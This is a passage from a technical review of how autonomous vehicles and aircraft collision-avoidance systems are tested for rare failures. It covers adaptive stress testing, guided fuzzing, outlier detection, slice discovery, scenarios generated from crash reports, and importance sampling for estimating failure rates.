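where Q is the estimated total reward, N the number of visits to that point and n the number of visits to the branch. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. On reaching a new point, the algorithm finishes the run with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update Q along the path.

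Koren and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose the disturbances. It found more likely collisions than tree search did, and they reported that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps. But they multiplied the average number of steps for tree search by 100 to account for the repeated runs needed for confidence. Without that factor, tree search still needed more steps than the network in two scenarios, but in the third it needed only about 18,500, compared with 800,000 for the network.

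### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The agent influenced how they flew the rest of the time.

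ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers couldn't read. The agent therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing manoeuvres directly. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the algorithm could return to an earlier point by replaying them.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so one pilot began to climb while below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting coordination messages and failed to separate vertically. The developers already knew about this problem, so finding it is good evidence that the search finds real design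 faults, but not that it finds new ones.

A differential version looks for failures in one system that another would avoid. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, one containing the tested system and one the baseline. The total reward is

A − B + log p₁ + log p₂,

where A is R_E if the tested system fails and minus its miss distance if it doesn't, B is the same for the baseline, and the logarithms are summed over the steps in each simulator. The agent does best when the tested system fails and the baseline stays well clear.

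The researchers compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting encounters. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 did so with TCAS but not with ACAS X. Paths with the same start can be nearly identical, so it is probably fairer to compare the number of starting encounters they came from, which was ten for the 28 paths and 22 for the 39. These counts are not failure rates, but they agree with large random simulations in which ACAS X had fewer near collisions. The individual cases were more useful than the counts because they showed a weakness in ACAS X. It tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

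Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. A failure was a turn whose stated length did not match its geometry. Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | Run with first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method (repeatedly refits the sampling distribution to the best results) | 24 | 249 |
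| Random simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |

The search's lead in total failures is much larger than its lead in finding the first one. From about run 500, it concentrated on failures it had already found and produced more likely versions of them. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues acknowledged that some failures might differ only slightly. The 4,394 failures may therefore come from only a few faults.

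These studies are also weak evidence about learned systems. The logic of ACAS X came from numerical optimisation rather than training data, the car at the crosswalk followed a fixed driving formula, and the flight software was conventional. Adaptive stress testing needs no access to the system's internals, so it can run unchanged on a neural network. But miss distance may be a less reliable guide to a learned detector's failures if they lie among scenarios that the detector passes easily.

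### Failures nobody could avoid

A search that only minimises the gap M converges on the fastest car, at 20 m/s, and the nearest pedestrian, 10 m away. Even with no delay, the car would need 28.6 m to stop. Nearly half the collisions in the random sample described earlier are unavoidable in this sense. The tester can exclude them by requiring v²/(2a) < d. The search then moves to 20 m/s and just over 28.6 m, where only a car that braked almost instantly could stop, so it makes sense to include a reasonable reaction time in the condition as well.

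Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision in two of their three crosswalk scenarios. The third revealed a real weakness in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues changed the reward to exclude collisions in which the car had behaved properly. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that define safe distances and how a car must respond when it gets too close. With their settings, a car travelling at 11.1 m/s towards a stationary pedestrian is dangerously close at about 9 m and must brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. A collision counted only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run.

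With the original reward, most collisions were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to keep driving as a pedestrian walked out in front of it. The new reward works well as a filter, but what counts as a fault depends on the settings. For instance, Corso and colleagues assumed no reaction time because their simulated car had none.

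### The same failure again and again

In another experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues asked for 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. They then rewarded each new failure for its average distance from the paths in earlier ones. With the same number of search iterations, they got 15 failures caused by pedestrians, four in which the lead car braked too little and six in which the second car followed too closely. The reward clearly made the failures more varied, although 60% were still of the original kind. They did not combine this reward with the one for responsibility.

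Novelty search rewards unfamiliar behaviour whether or not the system fails. Quality-diversity search looks for tests that are both different and dangerous. For example, a tester could divide a map into cells by the car's speed and the pedestrian's direction when the two are closest. For each cell, the algorithm keeps only the test in which the car came closest to the pedestrian. A hundred tests in which a car travelling at 10 m/s hits a pedestrian coming from the left would fill only one cell. Like a coverage measure, though, the map reflects only the features the tester chose.

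### Dead ends and simulator errors

Searches can also stop at a local minimum, a test on which the system does worse than on similar tests but not its worst overall. Suppose darker coats gradually raise the detector's delay to 0.9 s, and one unusual pattern raises it to 1.5 s. A search that starts with plain coats may try darker and darker ones and never reach the pattern. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, list this as a weakness of their method. Restarting from different tests and using some runs on unpromising ones both help.

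Bak and colleagues tested a car in a simulated race against an opponent that could drive 20% faster or slower in each second. Random testing found most crashes in the first turns, because a crash ended the run. To spread the search around the track, their algorithm repeatedly picked a random track position for the tested car and a random lead for its opponent, then continued from the most similar situation it had already reached. This requires a simulator that can save and reload its state.

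Given equal simulated time, this search found 1.4 to 4.7 times as many crashes as random testing across five planners, but only 1.1 to 3.0 times as many distinct crashes when the researchers grouped them by location. The gain was largest in places that random testing rarely reached. For one planner, random testing found 2 crashes in the second half of the track, while the search found 219.

A search for extreme results is also likely to find errors in the simulator. If a simulator draws a pedestrian badly from one angle, the detector may fail there, and the algorithm will return to that angle because it gives low scores. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for choosing tests in simulators based on world models, penalises runs that are likely to contain such artefacts and counts them separately, so that simulator errors aren't mistaken for failures of the car.

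Adaptive stress testing limits unrealistic behaviour by preferring likely disturbances, but how well this works depends on the accuracy of the probability model. In the aircraft study, some near collisions involved a pilot suddenly flying towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these cases even rarer than their model predicted, because it left out the early warnings that make real pilots aware of nearby traffic.

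### Guided search against random testing

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five guided methods with random testing on learned agents. The agents controlled an underpowered car climbing a hill, a two-legged walking robot and a car in the CARLA simulator. Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times.

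To remove impossible tests, they counted a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded in the same conditions. This filter is sensible, but it also discards real faults that both agents share. In CARLA, the second agent failed 2.5% of random tests.

| Average results | Walking robot: failures | CARLA: runs | CARLA: failures | CARLA: kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
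| MDPFuzz (changes earlier tests, favouring sensitive ones) | 11,945 | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz (quality-diversity search) | 7,330 | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model (generates unusual tests) | 1,050 | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz (seeks novelty) | 1,000 | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz (stops runs that resemble earlier ones) | 97 | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing came second on the walking robot and also on the hill, where it found 5,731 failures against 5,861 for MDPFuzz. It did well partly because it spent no time choosing tests. On the walking robot, it completed 444,764 runs while QDFuzz completed 131,919. But 5.6% of QDFuzz's runs failed, compared with 1.8% for random testing, so QDFuzz would probably have found more failures with an equal number of runs.

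In CARLA, most methods completed a similar number of runs because the simulator took most of the time. Three of the five guided methods beat random testing. But the results of MDPFuzz and QDFuzz varied greatly between repetitions, with standard deviations of 55% and 68% of their averages. G-Model beat random testing by less than MDPFuzz did, but more consistently.

The last column shows why ranking methods by the number of failures can be misleading. The researchers grouped failures by how the car moved, and MDPFuzz found the most failures in CARLA but the fewest kinds. Even QDFuzz, which is designed for variety, found fewer kinds than random testing. The methods rarely found failures from the same starting conditions, which is a good reason to use more than one method.

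A small set of failures can also be more useful than a large one. Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on the failures from each method, then ran all six methods again. Retraining on the failures from SeqDivFuzz, the smallest set, reduced the number of failures that each method found by between 2% and 80%. Retraining on the failures from QDFuzz instead increased the number that MDPFuzz found by 31%.

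Claims that guided search beats random testing have not always been replicated. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a failed attempt to replicate one such result, for reinforcement learning combined with a search for several kinds of failure at once. The researchers then redesigned the agent to suit the task better, and the new version did beat random testing. Guidance can help, but a tester should check that it does on the system in question, which requires only a batch of random runs for comparison.

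### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They could not tell whether a near collision was impossible from those starting positions or the search had missed one. Their tree search converges on the best answer as the number of runs grows without limit, but it is not guaranteed to find that answer within the 2,000 runs they used for each encounter.

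A tester can use a search to rule out failures between the tested cases if they know how fast the result can change from one case to the next. In the braking formula with a delay of 0.5 s, raising the speed by 1 m/s reduces the gap by at most 3.4 m at speeds below 20 m/s. If the tester tries every whole-number speed from 5 to 20 m/s at one distance, any speed in between is within 0.5 m/s of a tested one, so its gap is at most 1.7 m smaller. If every tested gap is at least 1.7 m, there is no collision at any speed in that range. Testers have no such limit on how fast a learned detector's delay can change between cases.

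If random runs produce no failures, they support a statistical upper limit on how often failures occur under the sampled conditions. A guided search that finds no failures doesn't directly support such a limit, because it chooses each test based on earlier ones. Either result covers only the conditions that the algorithm could vary.

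## How does machine learning find conditions the test plan left out?

A written test plan can miss a failure in three ways. It may list the right variables but leave out a combination of them, such as a white coat under dim street lighting. It may leave out a variable. In the standard IIHS night test, for example, the dummies' clothes never vary, so repeating the test cannot reveal the effect of clothing. Or the plan may include the right test but have no rule against what the car does in it, so the test oracle passes the run.

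Searching over the variables listed in a test plan can find a missing combination of them, but it can't find a variable or rule that the plan left out, and neither can a Good–Turing estimate. To find those, testers need evidence from outside the plan, such as driving logs, known errors and crash reports. There is usually too much of this evidence to read, so they use machine learning to pick out the parts worth testing.

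### Outliers in driving logs

In outlier detection, a model learns what ordinary recordings look like and scores new ones by how badly they fit. Testers turn the highest-scoring recordings into tests, without having to specify in advance what would make a recording unusual.

One suitable model is an autoencoder, because it rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is

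e = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the original picture, x′ᵢ is its brightness in the rebuilt one, and n is the number of pixels. Suppose an autoencoder has learned from pedestrians in plain, dark clothes, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Four pixels from two new coats might give these results:

| Coat | Original pixels | Rebuilt pixels | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
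| Plain | 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Reflective strips | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.125 |

The coat with strips scores 25 times as high as the plain one, but the bright strips may cover only 1% of the pixels in a full camera picture. If their squared error is 0.25 and the rest of the picture has the ordinary error of 0.005, the average is about 0.0075, only 1.5 times the usual score. An unfamiliar shopfront could easily raise the score more. Scoring each pedestrian separately would help, but it requires finding the pedestrians first.

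In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) used reconstruction error to warn of failures during a drive. Their program, SelfOracle, sets its alarm threshold from the spread of errors in normal driving, so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. At 20 pictures per second, a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 pictures would mean one about every eight minutes. In 72 simulations with added darkness, rain or snow, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. These conditions change most of the picture, so they should be much easier to detect than a coat.

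Outlier detection also works on movement. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, divided recordings from a US motorway into 28,982 five-second scenes. They trained a network to predict how up to seven vehicles would move in the second half of a scene, and scored each scene by its largest prediction error. They then used an isolation forest, an algorithm that treats a point as an outlier if a few random splits can separate it from the others.

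This method flagged 2,832 scenes. Two simpler methods missed 388 of them: a rule that flags any scene with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision, and an isolation forest that used only physical measures such as distance and acceleration. In one of the 388, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly, but the time to collision never fell below 1.5 seconds.

The flagged scenes were more dangerous on average, but the outlier score was only weakly related to danger. Its rank correlation with each of five danger measures was at most about 0.31 in absolute value. About a third of the flagged scenes never came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and the method did not flag 1,575 of the 3,507 scenes that did. People drove all the cars in these scenes, so a tester would still have to rebuild a flagged scene in a simulator to see how the system under test handles it.

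Some outliers are faulty data. *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2020) proposes using outliers found by an autoencoder both as a source of test cases and to find sensor errors, and suggests checking the camera and lidar recordings to tell the two apart. It is also hard to measure how many important cases a method misses. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses a substitute for correct labels because labelling extreme scenarios by hand is impractical.

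### Novelty that the features leave out

A detector can flag something as unusual only if its features capture the difference. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) describes three detectors for driving video. One models the appearance of the scene, another the relative motion of two road users, and the third the behaviour of individual objects. If a pedestrian in an unusual coat walks normally, only the appearance detector could flag the pedestrian.

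Many methods, including surprise adequacy, use the tested network's own features to measure how far a new input lies from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a basic weakness of this approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily. When a dog picture was paired with a picture from a familiar class, the dog was scored as more unusual only about 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

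A pedestrian detector may likewise have learned nothing about reflective material, because it could tell people from lamp posts without it. The researchers found that keeping only the most relevant features improved detection of new inputs by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed examples of those inputs to choose the features, and a tester looking for an unplanned condition has none. The best features for one kind of novelty also worked worse for others.

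### From a group of errors to a new variable

If testers already have some failures, they can look for what the failures have in common. A slice is a group of inputs that share a property and on which the system does worse than average. Slice discovery usually works as follows:

1. Run the system on pictures with known correct answers.
2. Use a separate network to turn each picture into a list of features.
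3. Group pictures that have similar features and similar errors.
4. Describe in words what the pictures in each group share.

If most of the pictures in one group show pedestrians in reflective coats whom the system missed, the tester can add "reflective coat" to the list of variables, even though nobody had labelled the pictures by clothing.

The description may be wrong, however. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to describe where an object detector failed. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 pictures. The slice discovery algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot chose some of the groups, and others were random selections of errors. The researchers then found more pictures that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points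 below its accuracy on that type of object overall.

By this standard, 73% of the descriptions from Domino were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot and 35% from random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Slice discovery can help, but testers would waste a lot of effort if they acted on every description.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures in a group were no more reliable than the rest. They were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two algorithms. The researchers suspect this is because the algorithms favour errors when choosing pictures. For example, if a detector missed 20 pedestrians in red coats but found 2,000 others in red coats, an algorithm might show only the 20. The three students who saw each group also often disagreed, with all three giving equivalent descriptions for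 only a quarter of the algorithms' groups. A tester who suspects that reflective coats matter should therefore compare the same pedestrian with and without one before drawing that conclusion.

Newer methods make the descriptions more precise. *HiBug2* (2025) is one of several that use descriptive tags, partly because earlier algorithms often produced groups with no clear common property. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours small, uniform groups over large, mixed ones, which is useful when small differences matter, such as between a reflective jacket and reflective strips.

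*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with descriptions of possible weaknesses. A language model suggests some, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and adds others based on captions of the pictures. A second model, which handles both pictures and text, scores how well each object fits each description. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises. It looks for the steepest rise in any of many small sets of objects. Chance could easily produce such a rise, but the researchers also tried a stricter version that requires a significant correlation.

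On the researchers' benchmark, the method's precision among its top ten results was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for earlier methods. Three experts defined the benchmark's 42 types of error, and the researchers replaced all other errors with correct answers. The result is therefore good evidence that the method can recover known weaknesses, but it can't show whether the method finds weaknesses the experts missed.

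### Near misses in runs that passed

Slice discovery needs failures, but passing runs can also contain useful evidence. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a program that finds near misses in passing simulations and tries to turn them into failures. It uses the positions, speeds and turning of the car and other road users to forecast where their paths might cross. It then cuts a short clip around each of the riskiest moments and reruns it with changes, such as a different model for the nearest vehicle or a different steering angle.

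The researchers tested two learned driving systems in CARLA, starting from 103 passing routes for InterFuser and 111 for TransFuser. They took up to four ten-second clips from each route and ran four altered versions of each clip. To judge the forecasts, they also chose some clips at random and others by SelfOracle's reconstruction error. For InterFuser, they also tried a clip around every second of each route.

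| Average collisions found | InterFuser | TransFuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| Moments chosen by SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Moments chosen by Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |
| Every second | 233.3 | not run | – |

Foresee found 129% more collisions than random choice and 38% more than SelfOracle. Most of the gain came from InterFuser. For TransFuser, Foresee's advantage over random choice was very small compared with the scatter in the results. SelfOracle found twice as many InterFuser collisions as random choice, which also supports using outliers to choose tests. Foresee probably did better than SelfOracle because a car about to cross the road can look ordinary to a camera.

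For InterFuser, Foresee found only 40% of the collisions that the exhaustive search found, but it took 6.4 hours instead of 66.5. Some of the collisions it missed may have started from moments that did not look risky. In one type of scenario, the exhaustive search produced collisions from moments when the forecast time to collision was more than 30 seconds.

The collision counts may overstate the number of real faults. Foresee can choose any steering angle the simulator accepts, so it may steer another car straight into the tested one. The researchers did not separate out collisions the tested car could not have avoided.

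Near misses can reveal the effect of a variable that nobody has listed. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian's coat might delay braking so that the car only just stops in time. A program that tracks movement could flag this run without any information about clothing. The tester would still have to work out that the coat was the cause.

### Odd behaviour that breaks no rule

Foresee counts only collisions, so it misses other kinds of failure. Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, look for rare behaviour without a rule defining failure. They record the sequence of modes a system goes through, such as the gears of an automatic transmission. A car approaching a pedestrian might normally cruise, brake and stop. If it cruises, brakes, cruises again, brakes and stops, it may pass a collision test, but an engineer would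 want to know why it released the brakes.

The method is a search algorithm and does not itself involve learning. It assumes that if two tests produce the same sequence, every test between them will too, so it skips those tests and tries conditions far from those already covered. On one simulated navigation problem, it found an average of 136 sequences in 5,000 runs, while random testing found fewer than half as many in 100,000. Its average speed-up across 16 such problems was about sixfold.

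This may not carry over to learned systems, because the method relies on a form of interpolation. Wehbe and Bak suggest occasionally testing inside the skipped regions as a safeguard. They also counted different sequences rather than faults, so the idea that engineers most need to see the rare sequences remains a hypothesis. Someone has to review those sequences and add a rule to the oracle if the behaviour is wrong.

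### Tests built from crash reports

Crash reports are a more direct source of conditions that a plan may have left out. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) builds tests from crash reports that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, collects on automated vehicles. A language model, GPT-5.2, rewrites the account of a crash to suit the simulator, turns it into a concrete scenario, and adjusts the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together.

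Of 2,295 reports, 1,911 included an account of what happened. The researchers kept the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning left or right, because the simulator could easily reproduce those movements. They sorted these into 20 groups and generated one scenario for each. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their group in road type, vehicle movements and the presence or absence of a work zone.

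The system under test followed a fixed driving formula that kept a safe distance from a vehicle ahead but often hit the cones in work zones. Only nine of the 235 crashes involved a work zone, so a random sample of 20 reports might well have included none. All four scenarios that produced a collision before any adjustment contained cones, though in one the language model had added them by mistake. In another scenario, the car kept a safe distance but wobbled needlessly, which a collision rule would not have detected.

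Much of what was unusual in the reports never reached the simulator. The researchers discarded 88% of the crashes that had an account, including those in which a vehicle was reversing. The language model replaced crashes that the simulator could not reproduce, and it invented details when a report had too few, so some scenarios may not correspond to any real crash. The method does not yet vary what the car's cameras would record, so it would not test a detail such as a pedestrian's coat even if a report mentioned it.

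### Scenarios from generative models

Language models can also write scenarios without a crash report. *LAST-V2X* (2026) describes a system that turned 100 plain descriptions of traffic into simulated scenes for testing safety functions that rely on radio messages between vehicles. With communication working normally, the scenes produced no collisions or communication failures, and the simulated vehicles stayed within 0.15 m of their intended paths. These results are good evidence that the scenes are physically sensible and don't create false failures, but they don't show that the scenes uncover new failures.

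Generated scenarios still need checking. In *TrafficAlign* (2026), researchers compared 120 scenario files from a language model with versions people wrote from the same descriptions, and 13 of the generated files contained invented details. Adding a validation step also made the tests more effective, raising the collision rate of the tested driving models from 87.3% to 92.5%.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses two language models, a "student" and a "teacher", to generate scenarios that lead to collisions. The researchers estimated which collisions were avoidable, but only with a simplified formula for the vehicles' motion. They acknowledge that their results do not show whether the methods they compared found different kinds of failure. This matters to a tester looking for unplanned conditions, because a new method adds little if it repeats failures that a search that needs less computation would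 find.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can change the appearance of a simulated scene. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses them to add new conditions to a driving simulator and rejects pictures that fail a validity check. The models could also have drawn snow, but the researchers left out snow and rain because a car should drive differently on a slippery road. The original steering commands would then no longer be a fair test oracle, the standard for judging whether the car drove correctly.

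An unusual coat is particularly hard for image models to generate. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that diffusion models have sometimes failed to follow instructions about details such as the colour of clothing, and that most large image models learn mainly to produce ordinary pictures. Using another model to check the results only partly solves the problem, because such checking models agreed with people about 70% of the time in the tasks the survey describes.

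Generators also depend on what people have already recorded or described. In *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on 520 sudden lane changes, taken from recordings of more than 110,500 vehicles on German motorways. It can produce new variations of these manoeuvres, but it has no examples of other kinds of emergency to learn from. A language model has a wider range because it has learned from text about many subjects besides driving. It could suggest reflective strips even if no driving log shows them, because people have written about what roadworkers wear, but people who know the work can suggest them too.

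## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated?

A failure found by a search algorithm may happen every day on real roads or only once in a century. In a setting as varied as city traffic, it is easy to show that some failure exists. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) therefore set out to estimate how often failures occur and which kinds are most likely. They want the probability p that a run fails when every condition occurs as often as it would in real use.

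### Miles without a failure

The simplest method is to run the system under ordinary conditions and count failures. Suppose n independent runs produce none. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

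*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. By the 3/n rule, that showed only that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, which is over 200 times the human rate. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

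The 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only if no one dies during the test. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A fleet of 2,000 cars could cover that distance in under eight months, but Kalra and Paddock wanted evidence before the cars went on sale, and few developers have that many cars by then.

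The rule also assumes that nothing important changes during the test. For a car, this means that the system, its environment and the pattern of driving all have to stay the same, according to Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A developer who retrains the detector every month therefore can't simply add the months of testing together.

### How many runs a direct estimate needs

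To estimate p itself, a tester needs to observe some failures. If k of n runs fail, the estimate is k/n, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error e. For small p,

e ≈ 1/√(p·n), so n ≈ 1/(p·e²).

The relative error depends on the expected number of failures, p·n, so an error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. Kalra and Paddock wanted to estimate the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, which takes 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for their fleet of 100 cars. For a car twice as safe, the distance doubles.

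Simulation removes the danger of testing, but estimating a small failure probability p still requires many runs. If p is one in a million, estimating it with an error of 10% requires 100 million runs. At one second each, they would take more than three years on a single computer.

### Sampling rare conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating rare conditions more often than they occur, then reweighting the results. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 wears reflective strips, and a tester puts strips on the pedestrian in half of 1,000 runs. Each run with strips then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a run. If the car hits 250 of these pedestrians and no others, the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, or 0.00005. This matches the rate expected if the car hits half of the pedestrians who wear strips, since they are one in 10,000 of all pedestrians.

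In general, let P(x) be the natural probability density of condition x and q(x) the density that the tester uses instead. Let F(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. Then

p = ∫ F(x)·P(x) dx = ∫ F(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·q(x) dx.

The tester can therefore draw runs from q, give each failed run the weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x), give each passed run a weight of zero, and average the weights over all the runs. The expected value of this average is the true probability of failure, as long as q is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

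The savings can be enormous. Suppose a single disturbance x, such as a measurement error, follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the system fails when x is above 4.75. The failure probability is about 1.02 in a million, so plain sampling needs about 98 million runs for a 10% error. Now let the tester draw x from a bell curve of the same width centred at 4.75. The weight is

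w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 4.75)²/2) = e^(11.28 − 4.75x).

Half the runs now fail. A failure at x = 4.75 has a weight of about 12.6 millionths, and one at x = 5.25 about 1.2 millionths. The weights of all failed runs average 2.03 millionths. Because only half the runs fail, the estimated failure probability is half that average, or 1.02 millionths, which matches the true value.

The number of runs depends on how much the weights vary. For a bell curve centred at c, the general formula is

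n = (R − 1)/e², with R = e^(c²)·Q(4.75 + c)/p²,

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With c = 4.75, R is 6.38, so a 10% error takes about 540 runs instead of 98 million.

Producing more failures does not always improve the estimate. If the tester centres the bell curve at 8, more than 99.9% of runs fail, but reducing the error to 10% takes about 94,000 runs. Most of the failures are far more extreme than those that would really occur, so they have tiny weights, and the estimate depends on a few runs near 4.75.

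### The region that nobody sampled

Suppose the system also fails when x is below −4.75, which doubles the true failure rate to 2.03 in a million. A tester who doesn't know this and still samples around 4.75 has about a one in 10²¹ chance per run of reaching the new region. After 540 runs, the tester will report a failure rate of 1.02 in a million with an error of 10%. The 95% range, about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million, is well below the true rate.

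Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. The estimate remains correct on average, because a run that landed in the missed region would have a weight of around 10¹⁵ and make up for all the others. But such a run is too rare to see in practice, and the usual check, the scatter of the results, does not reveal the problem. The missed region can also account for most of the failures. If the second kind of failure began at −4 instead, the true rate would be about 32 times the reported one.

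The cure is easy once the tester knows about both regions. Drawing half the runs around 4.75 and half around −4.75 gives the right answer at no extra cost:

| Runs drawn from | Share that fail | Runs for a 10% error | Typical estimate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 0.0002% | 49 million | 2.03 |
| Around 4.75 only | 50% | 540, judging by the scatter | 1.02 |
| Half around each of 4.75 and −4.75 | 50% | 540 | 2.03 |

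*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that finding every region can take too much computation when there are many variables. Nor is it always necessary. If the second region began at −6, it would add only 0.1% to the failure rate, and missing it would do no harm. But a tester can't know how much an undiscovered region contributes.

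One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the runs from ordinary conditions. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a method for finding failures. A surrogate model, trained on a different agent from the one under test, predicts where failures are likely, and the testers correct it as real results come in. Because some runs always come from ordinary conditions, the method will eventually reach every failure region even if the surrogate is wrong, but this can take a long time. If one run in ten is ordinary, the tester would need almost 10 million runs on average to reach the region below −4.75 once.

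Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead. They train a classifier on earlier runs to mark out an area that contains every failure and probably some passes, then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of that whole area. If the classifier is poor, the bound is too high but still valid. The guarantee depends on the assumption that any condition more extreme than a failing one also fails, which is reasonable for speed and braking delay but doubtful for a learned detector. In the IIHS tests, for example, the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10, although the brighter light should have made detection easier.

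### Learning where to sample

In the examples so far, the tester knew where the failures were. Several methods learn this from the runs, usually by using how close each run came to failing.

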